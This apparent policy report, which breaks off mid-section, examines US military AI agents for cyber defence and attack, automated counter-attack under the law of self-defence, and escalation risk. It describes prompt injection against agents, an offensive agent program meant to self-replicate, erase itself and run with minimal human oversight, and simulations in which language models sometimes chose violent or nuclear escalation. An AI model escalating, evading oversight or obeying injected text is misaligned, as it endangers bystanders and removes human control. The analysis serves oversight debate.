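In spring 2026 the Army invited executives from 14 technology companies to discuss such an attack. In the scenario, a crisis in the Pacific in 2027, an adversary was using AI to launch "salvo after salvo" of attacks, which adapted to the Army's defences arguably faster than people could keep up, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The executives suggested responses, and officers questioned them.

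Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether the amount of human involvement should depend on the situation, since commanders might accept more risk in a war. Eubank told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for AI agents. The idea is similar to General Guetlein's plan for Golden Dome, and both leave open who would change the level of human involvement, and on what warning.

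The exercise could not show that human approval is too slow, because its premise was that attacks would outpace human defenders. It was also a seminar rather than a detailed simulation. Many of the advisers had products or services to sell. Amazon Web Services was among the participants named in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, and it later won one of the Army's contracts for defensive agents. None of this makes the scenario unrealistic, and officials had good reason to consult the companies that build the technology. But this group was unlikely to advise the Army to hire more analysts instead of using AI agents.

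Officials told Axios that the exercise was about protecting the Army's networks, not about attacking anyone else's.

### Task Force Lexington

In April Eubank's command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people, to build the agents. He revealed it in August. By then the command had 17 groups of agents searching the Pentagon's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). Other agents had acted as attackers in security tests.

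The task force trains each agent for one job that a person already does, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. The agent must pass the Army's job qualification before it gets a mission. By October the command had "mapped out" a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts. Human Cyber Protection Teams hunt for intruders on military networks.

Eubank said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, Ceder reported in Military Times. That is roughly 90 times as fast, but it is one general's example of one kind of work, and fast analysis is not necessarily accurate. The example shows why human checking could become a bottleneck. If a person took even two weeks to check the agent's analysis, checking would take up most of the time between starting the work and using it.

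#### How an agent gets permission to work alone

The command widens an agent's permissions one task at a time:

1. The agent practises its job in a sandbox, a closed test environment.
2. Staff let it work on the Army's part of the network and check what it does.
3. If it makes a mistake, they correct its method and retrain it.
4. A governance board decides whether the agent may do that task by itself or whether a person must stay involved.

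The board is probably the AI Governance Board described in the US Army's *Forging the Future*, which first oversaw an earlier AI tool. Eubank said the command starts with rules drawn from human experience and then asks how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

This process is more careful than the one the Army followed with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, because the command intends to check each task before it removes the human. But an agent with a clean record may still make many mistakes. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a mistake, a standard statistical rule of thumb implies that its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, it would make about 30 mistakes a day if the board let it take 10,000 actions a day. Intruders will also try to create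 situations that the agent has never met.

The board also has to be willing to withdraw a permission. An Aegis officer does this by turning the firing key to safe, but it would be harder for a command that had already moved its analysts to other work.

#### What had not changed by October

"All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop," Eubank said on 12 October, according to MeriTalk (2026). In August he had said the command had not let any agent accept risk on its own behalf, and in October he said none had strayed. The command was still working out which actions agents might take in response to an attack. Eubank saw the main question as whether people were ready to let them act at all.

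US Cyber Command, which directs military cyber operations across the services, took a similar position. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said the command was testing different levels of supervision but would never release a "human-out-of-the-loop tool", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

These statements are evidence that the permission has not yet widened. After six months of building agents and much talk of machine speed, the Army still had people involved in all of the agents' work. Six months is short, though, compared with the decades for which the Navy has restricted the use of Aegis's automatic setting.

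Eubank may also be using "in the loop" loosely. He described daily meetings in which people check the agents' work, which sounds more like later review than approval of each action. Daily review may be enough for an agent that only looks for intruders, but an agent that can disconnect computers could do a lot of damage in a day.

### Project Griffin

Project Griffin is the Army's attempt to move from finding intruders to stopping them automatically, which would take it from the second rung of the ladder to the fourth. In August the Army asked companies for an "Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node" that would take data from its many network sensors and respond through existing security tools, such as Microsoft Defender. The system would start with seven functions, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents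 that won’t run up token costs* (2026).

The Army required several safeguards:

- an audit trail that records every action
- confidence thresholds, which administrators can adjust by hand, for different levels of response
- a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds
- an undo function that reverses the agents' commands.

The kill switch stops only actions that are still pending, and software can finish many actions in a few seconds. Supervisors of a ship's gun have the same problem. The undo function helps with actions the switch misses. It can reconnect a computer, but if the computer was offline when a commander needed to send an order, the order will still be late.

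Companies sent 108 submissions in the week the request was open. The Army narrowed them to ten and planned two awards for 16 October. The awards, worth $2.6 million in total, went to Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. This is a small pilot, and a contract to develop automatic responses does not authorise anyone to use them.

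Still, Griffin would change the human role. Pugh said it would allow "an autonomous response within prescribed parameters of a human operator", or a response made with that operator. In the first arrangement, humans would be on the loop and would write the conditions in advance, as Aegis crews do. Pugh called it "something we haven't done". He presumably meant that the Army had not used AI agents in this way, since ordinary firewalls have long blocked traffic under preset rules.

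The Army also plans a deception project in which agents would lure attackers away from its most valuable systems and make them waste computing power on decoys.

### Why most alarms can be false

Pugh has said that Panoptic Junction, the Army's AI monitoring system, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent. The rate of false alarms matters at least as much in deciding whether to act on its detections. The following numbers are hypothetical.

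Suppose a network records 10 million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 10 of them are hostile. The software detects 90 per cent of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of the harmless ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,000

Only 9 of about 1,009 alarms are real, even though the software correctly classifies 99.99 per cent of harmless events. Patriot had a similar problem in 2003, when friendly flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles.

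If an analyst needed five minutes to check each alarm, the day's alarms would take 84 hours, or full shifts for about eleven people. The alternative is to let the software respond to every alarm, and whether that is sensible depends on what the software does.

| Automatic response to every alarm | Assumed effect of one false alarm | Effect of 1,000 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Block a connection | 10 minutes' interruption | 167 hours of interruptions, spread over the network |
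| Isolate a computer | 4 hours offline | 4,000 hours of lost computer use |
| Disable the apparent attacker's computer | An innocent party loses a computer | 1,000 attacks on innocent parties |

A large organisation could tolerate the outcome in the first row. For each real intrusion the software stopped, there would be about 18 hours of short interruptions, and most users would just try again. The outcome in the second row would be very disruptive, though perhaps acceptable during a serious attack, and no sensible government would accept the third.

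Adjustable thresholds help here. Suppose the Army set a stricter threshold for isolating computers, so that the software caught only five of the ten hostile events but wrongly flagged just one harmless event in a million. The software would then isolate about 15 computers a day, ten of them by mistake, with 40 hours lost. It could still block connections at the lower threshold. But even the stricter threshold would be far too loose for hack-back, because the software would attack ten innocent parties a day.

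Attackers can deliberately make these numbers worse. An intruder who learns what triggers the defence could make it block or isolate the Army's own computers. AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only process. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which attacks defeated 12 published defences against such manipulation, with success rates above 90 per cent against most of them. Some newer models are much harder to fool, but an agent that constantly reads material written by intruders will encounter many attempts. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned that vulnerable agents "roaming around" the network could leave the Army more exposed than before.

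### From defence to disruption

Griffin's published requirements cover only the Army's own network. National policy separates defence from attack less sharply. The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026) commits the government to using "agentic AI in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption". Just Security interprets this as a shift towards using agents for both defence and attack. That is probably right, because the strategy also encourages private companies to "identify and disrupt adversary networks".

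The phrase puts two very different activities under one policy goal, but it does not authorise an agent to attack anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that the strategy suggested a more aggressive posture but that it was unclear whether the administration would ask for new powers. When the Army announced the contracts, Pugh connected Project Griffin to this strategy and repeated its aim of expanding both network defence and disruption, so a defensive pilot has the same official justification as an offensive one would.

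In August 2026 a presidential memorandum authorised vetted private companies to carry out offensive operations against foreign cybercriminals, according to Mondaq's *Declassified* (2026). The decision gave new authority to people rather than software, but it could matter more for automation later if those companies use agents to carry out the operations.

#### ECHOTRIBBLE

The Army is also seeking AI agents that would attack adversaries' networks. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents from an Army Cyber Command programme code-named ECHOTRIBBLE. The agents would move through a network by themselves and "neutralize" targets. *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, according to a document for contractors, the programme is mainly for offensive missions, and neutralising a target means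 disabling it, temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

In one scenario, someone loads the agent onto a laptop. It finds other devices on the same network and makes versions of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer. When it has finished, it erases itself. Operators could set triggers in advance for what and where to attack. But the agent would report back as little as possible to avoid discovery, and it "must operate with minimal human oversight".

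Supervision is harder here than in Griffin because the agent has to stay hidden in an enemy's network. A defensive agent can send its administrators a record of every action because they own the network, but a hidden agent may reveal itself each time it contacts its operators. If it also works on a network with no outside connection, as the Army wants, nobody can stop it remotely. It would then resemble a Harpy that has already begun its search, except that it could also copy itself.

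Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, worried that such an agent might pass through an American water utility that the adversary was using as a base and damage it on the way, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. Novotny has said that existing military rules deal with risks to hospitals and schools, and that his command checks that a model does what it should. That check will be harder for software that has to improvise on a network its operators have never seen.

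No working ECHOTRIBBLE tool is publicly known, so the documents do not contradict Eubank's statement that a human was in the loop for all current work, but they show that his command wants some future agents to have much less supervision. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would not require a senior review of an ECHOTRIBBLE tool, because it excludes cyberspace.

### Did attack grow out of defence?

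The dates do not fit a simple progression from defence to attack. The Army presented ECHOTRIBBLE to companies in June and published a notice about it in July, but did not ask for proposals for Project Griffin until August. Offensive and defensive work also went together from the beginning. The machines in DARPA's 2016 contest did both, Army Cyber Command has had both jobs since 2010, and Task Force Lexington's first agents included exploitation analysts as well as data engineers.

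The technology may even favour attack. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that an offensive agent can be useful if it does one narrow task well, while a defensive agent has to work continuously across a large, changing network without disrupting its owner's operations. They therefore expect human-agent teams to be ready for offensive missions before autonomous defence is ready for real networks. If they are right, the military is unlikely to learn to trust these agents in defence first.

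On present evidence, defensive and offensive agents developed side by side, both driven by better AI and a fear of falling behind. There is no public evidence that ECHOTRIBBLE uses Lexington's software or that officials approved it because defensive agents had performed well. A nonprofit, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, is developing ECHOTRIBBLE with the command and an Army technology centre. Some evidence does suggest that defensive work could influence offensive work. Eubank describes a single framework of guardrails for securing, defending and attacking networks, so a good record on defence could make the board more willing to loosen the rules for attack. The task force also shares its tools with other military cyber organisations.

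#### A cycle that pushes agents into use

Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describe how that fear could feed on itself:

1. Agents are unreliable, hard to understand and open to manipulation, so operators do not trust them.
2. Commanders delay using them, which leaves officials with too little experience to write good rules.
3. Without good rules, advances in AI help attackers as readily as defenders.
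4. As attackers adopt agents, defenders come under pressure to use their own before anyone has fixed the original problems.

The last step is easy to see in Army officials' statements. Pugh told the October conference that the Army could not "shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears". The third step is less convincing, because better rules for American forces would not have stopped the Chinese group from using a commercial coding agent. The cycle also comes from three months of expert discussion rather than measurement, so it is hard to say how strong its links are.

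The cycle's first two steps slow automation. In October 2026 they seemed to be having the stronger effect, since the Army still kept people involved in everything the agents did. Lexington's approach could weaken the cycle if the command uses its supervised agents to find faults and write better rules, rather than mainly to build a case for removing supervision.

Offensive agents could strengthen the last step. If the United States deployed software that spread through foreign networks by itself, other countries would have the same reason to automate their defences that American officials now give for automating theirs. Some would probably build similar weapons. This could happen even if neither side had started with a narrow defensive system.

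NATO separates cyber defence from attack more clearly. It defends its own networks but has no offensive cyber force, and relies on member states that volunteer to carry out attacks. In 2018 a NATO research group published a design for an autonomous defensive agent that might have to delete or quarantine software. The group allowed such destructive actions only on the computer where the agent was running, whereas the US Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE's agents to copy themselves from one machine to the next.

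## Automated counter-attack and the law of self-defence

In August 2014 Wired magazine published an interview with Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Snowden said the agency was working on a program called MonsterMind. He said it would watch internet traffic for signs of a foreign cyber attack, block the attack and automatically fire back. MonsterMind would have acted on other people's computers, possibly in other countries, unlike the defensive agent that NATO's researchers later designed.

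Reports cited different evidence for MonsterMind and disagreed about how far along it was. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* relied on the interviews and described the program as planned. SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show* cited a leaked document and described it as under development. Duck of Minerva's *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?* (2014), a post on an international relations blog, assumed that the NSA was already using it. The agency would not discuss the program. There is no public evidence that the NSA ever finished MonsterMind or used it to attack anyone.

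*Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020) describes Tutelage, a defensive tool that inspected three million packets of data a second on an unclassified Pentagon system. In 2017 the Pentagon paid for Voltron, a project to find, patch and exploit software flaws automatically, using technology from the winner of DARPA's 2016 contest. The contract described defensive uses, though the system could also have helped attackers. Voltron clearly reused the contest technology, but it is not an example of a defensive tool becoming an offensive one, because the contest machines already both attacked and defended.

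### Why firing back differs from blocking

A defender can block a connection without knowing who is behind it, but needs to know before striking back. This is difficult because attackers usually route their attacks through other people's machines. Snowden gave the example of someone in China who makes an attack appear to come from Russia, and then "we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital."

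Suppose an attacker routes an intrusion through several computers, and tracing software identifies each previous computer correctly 90 per cent of the time. With three steps to trace, the software finds the true source in 73 per cent of cases (0.9³), and with five steps it does so in 59 per cent. A system that automatically counter-attacked the computer it identified would hit the wrong one about a quarter of the time with three steps and two-fifths of the time with five.

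Better tracing would not stop automated counter-attacks from harming bystanders. An attacker might take over 10,000 home and office computers and use them to flood a network with traffic. Software that correctly identified and disabled them all would harm their owners and leave the attacker's own computer untouched. If the software only blocked their traffic, the owners would temporarily lose access to that one network.

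A counter-attack on the right computer can also go wrong. Snowden told Wired that the NSA accidentally broke a major Syrian internet router while trying to hack it in 2012, temporarily cutting off internet access. The operation was apparently planned, without the time pressure of an automatic response. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, accepted that the country might need automated cyber counter-attacks. But he warned that one could inadvertently crash an aircraft, as Deeks reports.

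A Duck of Minerva post had no legal or moral objection to the blocking half of MonsterMind, but argued that once software has blocked an attack, there is no good reason to strike back without human oversight. This argument is convincing when the block works, but the case is harder when an attack continues because the defender cannot block it.

MonsterMind would also have needed access to almost all private communications entering the United States, according to Snowden. A ship's gun needs no comparable access to civilian communications. A congressional subcommittee had concluded in 2010 that tracing every interaction on a network was impractical and probably unconstitutional.

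### The prediction of 2018

In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, the international lawyers Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) make the fullest argument that automated self-defence will widen. They observe that existing automated defences tend to be fixed systems that react to incoming threats and limit the damage. They expect machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following only hand-written rules, to make automation possible in many more settings. Systems that use it could draw on the resources of an entire armed force and launch counter-attacks.

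Their examples range from modest to very ambitious:

1. An uncrewed underwater vehicle recognises a foreign weapons platform and responds almost instantly when that platform fires a missile.
2. Programmers add the idea of an imminent threat, so the vehicle can act before the other side fires.
3. The military links the vehicle to other systems, which can join in a counter-offensive.
4. Another algorithm recommends which targets to hit, for example a command centre instead of the missile site.

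The vehicle in the first step already has a harder task than Phalanx, because it must move through a complicated environment and interpret what it encounters. By the fourth step, automation has spread from a single engagement to much of a state's response.

Deeks and colleagues give several reasons to expect automated self-defence to spread. Cyber operations can happen too fast for people to take part. Officials fear losing to an enemy whose machines act without waiting for permission. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyberspace. A military could keep a human on the loop, but commanders will be tempted to rely on the algorithm alone because much of the value of an automatic response is its speed. Deeks and colleagues also mention an attack that kills a country's leaders, which may leave nobody to authorise a response.

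These reasons better support the view that narrow and wider systems share a common cause than the view that narrow systems lead to wider ones. The article is also a forecast, based largely on official statements and studies of what might be possible. Eight years later, the US Army still said that a human was in the loop for all its cyber agents' work.

#### How a machine could start a war that nobody chose

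Deeks and colleagues worry that automated self-defence could arise by less obvious routes than a government letting a computer make the final decision to go to war, which they regard as science fiction for now.

One risk is that leaders defer to the algorithms. They might make the final decision after one algorithm has assessed the threat, another has predicted the enemy's response and a third has recommended a target. A small bias in the first result would distort the second and then the third. An official who wrongly overruled the machine would also face serious blame.

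Two automatic systems could also exchange attacks and put their owners in an armed conflict before either government knew about it. Something similar happened in the stock market crash of 2010, when automatic trading programs reacted to each other in ways their owners had not intended.

Someone could also start such an exchange on purpose. Suppose State X knows how State Y's defences respond. It takes over computers in State Z's power grid and uses them to attack Y. Y's software strikes back and damages the grid, which gives Z a reason to retaliate. X can make this more likely with forged videos and fake military messages, which Y's software may also treat as evidence that Z attacked. States have long staged attacks in other countries' names, but here X only has to fool a program whose responses it can study in advance.

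#### The safeguards

The lawyers accept that automatic cyber counter-attacks may sometimes be necessary, and propose these limits:

- The system should use the smallest effect that will halt the attack until a person can evaluate the situation.
- It should alert people when an exchange with another system starts to escalate rapidly.
- Political and military leaders should decide on any wider counter-offensive.
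- Developers should work closely with international lawyers, and states should settle in advance how many false alarms and missed attacks they will accept.
- Users should learn what the system cannot do and practise resisting the temptation to trust it too much.
- Where possible, the software should show what its estimate rests on, such as satellite images of troop movements, instead of only reporting a 90 per cent chance of attack.

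Most of these limits keep automated action close to what narrow defences already do. The alert is a weaker safeguard because software may finish many exchanges before anyone reads it.

Deeks added in 2020 that legislatures would need to take part much earlier. A parliament cannot debate a response that takes less than a second, but it can set limits on the software before the military uses it.

### What the law asks, and what software would have to judge

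The UN Charter bans states from using force against each other but makes an exception for self-defence. Self-defence is lawful only if it responds to an armed attack and is necessary, proportionate and reasonably prompt. Lawyers call the last requirement immediacy.

| Test | What the law asks | What software would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | Is the incoming operation grave enough? | How much harm the operation will do, and often who is behind it and what they intend |
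| Necessity | Would anything short of force be enough? | Whether blocking, disconnecting or a diplomatic protest could end the threat |
| Proportionality | Does the response go beyond what is needed to defeat the attack? | What a counter-attack will do to a foreign network, including effects on bystanders |
| Immediacy | Is the response close enough in time to the attack? | Whether the attack is still going on, has ended or is about to begin |

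The armed attack test alone would rule out a forcible response to most intrusions. American officials' examples of cyber operations that would count as force include causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a town and disabling air traffic control so that aircraft crash. Deeks notes that very few known cyber operations have caused damage on the scale of a use of force or an armed attack. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that a growing number of governments set the threshold lower, counting serious harm to computer systems even without physical damage.

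When an intrusion is unlawful but falls short of an armed attack, the victim may take countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful acts, such as disrupting the other state's networks, meant to persuade that state to stop breaking the law. A countermeasure against the wrong state cannot do this, so the software would still have to identify the state responsible.

Identifying an attacker can take people a long time. South Korea needed several weeks to attribute the sinking of one of its warships to North Korea. Malicious code may contain clues such as its author's language or fragments of earlier programs, but the author may have planted them.

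Deeks and colleagues ask what a victim could do if it could not identify its attacker. In their example, software on servers in State A causes explosions and deaths in State B. State A denies having written the software but refuses to shut the servers down. State B might claim a right to fire a missile at the server farm. Deeks and colleagues leave open whether it would have that right, and programmers have no settled answer to encode.

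Necessity and proportionality are also hard to encode because they are broad standards, and governments disagree about what they mean. Military software already estimates civilian harm from a particular strike, but proportionality in self-defence also requires a judgement about the overall harm to the other state and the aims of the response. Deeks and colleagues think software may eventually be able to make this judgement. They are more doubtful that it can predict an attack, because it would have relatively few recognised armed attacks since 1945 to learn from. Governments also bluff. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq moved troops towards the border again later that decade, and a program that had learned from the invasion might well have predicted another.

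A machine's speed clearly helps a state meet only the test of immediacy, and it can make necessity harder to satisfy. A classic formula from the 1840s allows force before an attack has landed if the need leaves "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A state that gives its software a tenth of a second to respond has itself removed the moment for deliberation, so it should not be able to use that design as proof that there was no time to think.

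### Three accidents under the sea

Deeks has since analysed three hypothetical accidents involving uncrewed underwater vehicles that patrol indefinitely and can fire missiles at the source of an attack or an imminent threat. These vehicles therefore cover a much larger area than a ship's gun, operate for much longer and can do more in response.

Two of State B's warships pass peacefully through State A's territorial sea, as international law allows. State A's vehicles misclassify this as an imminent attack and sink both ships. The system is flawed, perhaps because its developers used poor training data or made it too sensitive to threats, and they may never find out which.

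In a hypothetical case, State B secretly corrupts the data that State A uses to train its autonomous vehicles. The vehicles then mistake a cruise ship from State C, with 1,000 passengers, for a naval vessel about to attack. They fire at the cruise ship and at a naval operations centre in State C. Neither State A nor State C wanted a fight, and State C may not know that State B was involved.

State A's vehicles detect State B's vehicles just outside A's territorial sea. Nobody has hacked either state's system or made an obvious programming error.

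| Move | What happens | The defensive reason for the rule | How the other side could interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's vehicles approach slowly and use active sonar to learn about B's vehicles and their weapons | A wants to know what is near its coast | A is collecting data for an attack |
| 2 | B's vehicles jam the sonar | B wants to hide its equipment's characteristics | B is blinding A before an attack |
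| 3 | A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots nearby | A wants B to stop without hitting anything | A has attacked and missed |
| 4 | B's vehicles respond to any shot in their direction by firing missiles, and sink all of A's vehicles | B is returning fire | B has attacked A's navy |

A commander could justify each rule on its own, but together they lead to a battle. Neither state tested the combination because neither expected to meet another uncrewed system. Once the sonar is on, the remaining moves follow from rules the designers wrote months or years earlier.

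Changing any one rule could have prevented the battle. State A could have kept its distance or treated jamming as a nuisance. State B could have made its vehicles withdraw when they detected a shot. Deeks is more critical of A's move from jamming to gunfire, since jamming is not very threatening and A could have tried other warnings first. The United States does not regard warning shots as a use of force, but a machine may not recognise them as warnings.

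*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) quotes a scenario from a New York Times blog that is worse than the underwater battle, which destroys only machines. An Estonian soldier patrolling the Russian border trips and accidentally fires his rifle. A Russian robot treats the shots as an attack, and within a second robots on both sides have fired at the soldiers opposite, leaving a dozen dead or injured. A human patrol might also have fired, but perhaps someone would have seen the soldier trip and held fire.

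#### How replies can grow

Two systems can escalate even if both try to answer in proportion. Suppose each side's software overestimates the damage it has suffered by 20 per cent and replies with what it believes is equal force. The size of a reply is

nth reply = first attack × gⁿ

where *g* is the share of the perceived damage that a side returns, multiplied by its overestimate. Here *g* is 1 × 1.2. The tenth reply is about six times as large as the first attack and the twentieth is 38 times as large. At one reply a second, this takes 20 seconds.

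If each side returns only 80 per cent of the damage it perceives, *g* falls to 0.96 and the exchange slowly dies down. When the sides behave differently, the outcome depends on the product of their two values of *g*. A state that always answers with double force will therefore cause escalation unless its opponent answers with less than half.

Real exchanges won't follow this formula so neatly, but it shows why a rule limiting each response to the minimum needed to stop an attack is safer than a rule of equal retaliation. A fixed ceiling on automatic force would also help, because the exchange could not grow past it without a human decision.

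### Whether an honest mistake breaks the law

Neither the UN Charter nor the general rules on state responsibility specify how careful a state must be before using force in supposed self-defence. Deeks tentatively proposes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. Some state practice supports this. After an American cruiser shot down Iran Air 655, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for an honest mistake, and several other governments seemed to agree.

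For an automatic system, reasonable care would include good training data, realistic tests and a thorough legal review. Deeks also wants the state to require very high confidence in the system's performance, have its own hackers try to break in, and run it against a rival system before using it at sea. If governments think this is more than reasonableness demands, Deeks thinks they should adopt a stricter standard of "abundance of caution".

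Under the basic standard, State A might have broken no rule by sinking the two warships if it could prove its mistake was honest and reasonable. It would have to switch the vehicles off and test them again, and it might still owe compensation. With the further checks, it would probably either have caught the fault or be responsible for missing it.

In the cruise ship case, State A's legal responsibility depends partly on when State B corrupted the system. If B did so before A's tests, A should probably have noticed. If B broke in later despite good security, A has a better defence. A would need to contact State C at once and perhaps share technical evidence, because C would otherwise have good reason to think that A had attacked it. B may also have violated the ban on the use of force if it could foresee that the vehicles would fire on someone.

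When the two systems met, both states were probably at fault. By now a navy should expect its vehicles to meet other countries' vehicles.

Testing for such meetings would be difficult, however. If ten navies have these vehicles, there are 45 possible pairs, and if each navy's vehicles have five settings, there are 1,125 combinations before counting groups of three. A navy can test its own settings, but rivals keep theirs secret.

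The rival reading is strict liability, under which a state breaks the law if it uses force when no armed attack has actually occurred, however careful it was. One argument for this reading is that Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and does not mention reasonable belief. State B would also not have to accept the sinking of its warships as lawful because A's engineers had done their jobs well, and A would have more reason to limit what its vehicles could do. But a state would break the law even through an error that nobody could have prevented, which might discourage legitimate defence.

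Buchan argues that a state violates the ban on force if a reasonable state would have foreseen the harm. He rejects the common view that the state must have intended to use force, and he does not think it must have been negligent either. In one of his examples, a state hides an AI cyber weapon in a nuclear facility's isolated network. A technician accidentally releases it, and it damages computers in other countries. The state is responsible even if it took reasonable steps to contain the weapon, because an escape was foreseeable. It would not be responsible for an unforeseeable accident.

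Asking whether an error was foreseeable seems to suit automatic weapons better than asking only whether they were carefully engineered. Their designers know that even good testing will not prevent rare errors, and a state that deploys them anyway has accepted that risk on other countries' behalf. The weakness of this test is that almost any accident can look foreseeable afterwards. Under either test, the state cannot escape responsibility by blaming the algorithm, which Deeks and colleagues treat like a human agent of the state.

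### What simulations add

Recent experiments have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Running a country is a different job from controlling an underwater vehicle, so the results are more relevant to advice for leaders than to automatic weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) placed frontier models in seven kinds of nuclear crisis. Some had no deadline, while others ended after 12 to 20 turns. They also differed in whether the two sides had equal stakes and whether there was an incentive to strike first. The models chose from 30 options, each with a score. Complete surrender scored −95, a limited military probe 50, sustained bombardment 70, a nuclear threat 350 and a limited nuclear strike 450.

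The study found that the models reasoned in sophisticated ways, but a sophisticated player may still see an advantage in escalating. Eight of the 30 options in the study were ways to de-escalate, whereas the rules for the vehicles in the underwater battle contained no instruction to back down.

An earlier experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had eight AI agents each run a country without human oversight. They took turns to negotiate, send messages, make trade agreements or attack. In each simulation, all eight used the same model, either GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2 Chat or a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The researchers scored how far the agents escalated.

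*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that all five models showed some escalation, even from a neutral starting point. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but that most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. These rare cases matter most, because a system that starts a war in even one crisis out of 100 is not safe.

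These models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The agents also faced copies of themselves, while real rivals would use different systems. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* cites other evidence that language models often respond more aggressively than humans in military simulations. That comparison is more useful than an escalation score alone, since people escalate in war games too.

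*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains an extreme story on the same theme. Millions of drones guard hostile borders under fixed rules, and leaders tighten the rules during negotiations to look tough. The rules cover little at first but prescribe excessive counter-attacks, so one border violation sets off a chain of larger violations. The story offers a plausible political reason for rules to become harsher, though it is not evidence that this will happen. An experiment with language models would miss this reason unless it included the people who write the rules.

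### The case that machines could be more patient

There has been little escalation in cyberspace so far. Some scholars Deeks cites say this is because a victim may not have a suitable weapon ready and leaders often hesitate to respond. Deeks makes the reasonable but untested argument that autonomous systems could weaken both restraints, because they may find targets faster and make it harder for a government to signal its intentions.

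Machines also lack some of the human weaknesses that make crises dangerous. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys describes the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American warships were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. The crew had been out of contact with their commanders for two days, the temperature had reached 45°C, and some officers thought war had begun. They had permission to use nuclear torpedoes without asking Moscow, but the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent because he did not believe the Americans were attacking.

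People usually tell this story as an argument for human judgement, and it is one, but the heat and fear that nearly caused a launch would not have affected software. Leys argues that with the right rules, autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law and prevent unintended escalation. The outcome would depend heavily on those rules. The practice charges were in effect warning shots, and State B's underwater vehicles, which fire at anything that shoots in their direction, would have fired in response, which Arkhipov refused to do.

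An uncrewed vehicle can follow a rule that makes it wait longer than a submarine crew before firing in self-defence. If it waits to see whether the next shot hits, its owner may lose a machine but no sailors. Leaders sometimes choose not to strike back when an attack kills no one. In January 2020, after the United States had killed an Iranian general, Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq. The missiles killed no one, and the United States did not respond in kind.

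However, the 2023 American exception for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles suggests that militaries may not choose patience. Leys also cites Paul Scharre's argument that countries may be more willing to send autonomous weapons into a crisis because fewer of their own soldiers would be at risk. Dangerous encounters could therefore become more common even if each machine were less prone to overreact than a human crew.

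Delaying a response can also be dangerous. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that a delay of seconds can allow devastating damage, and that overly strict rules favour whoever attacks first. He would give victims some leeway over proportionality if they take precautions: studying an adversary's networks in advance, using a second system to monitor the autonomous one, helping to repair damage to bystanders and regularly reviewing how the software performs.

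Much of this argument supports fast blocking rather than fast counter-attack. If malicious commands are about to destroy a power station's generators, disconnecting its controls may stop the attack within a second. If the malicious software is already inside and needs no further orders, striking the computer that sent it won't stop it. An immediate counter-attack helps only when the attack still depends on a machine elsewhere, the defender can identify that machine, and disconnecting would fail or do comparable harm. A hospital network that has to stay online might be such a case. Even then, the defensive software would need permission only to interrupt that machine long enough for a person to decide what to do next.

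## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a contract exception for missile and cyber defence

A company that sells AI to a military can also limit automated self-defence through its contract. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but says it offered to allow missile defence. The Pentagon wanted no such limits, with or without exceptions, and in early 2026 it barred the company from defence work.

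### What the contract already allowed

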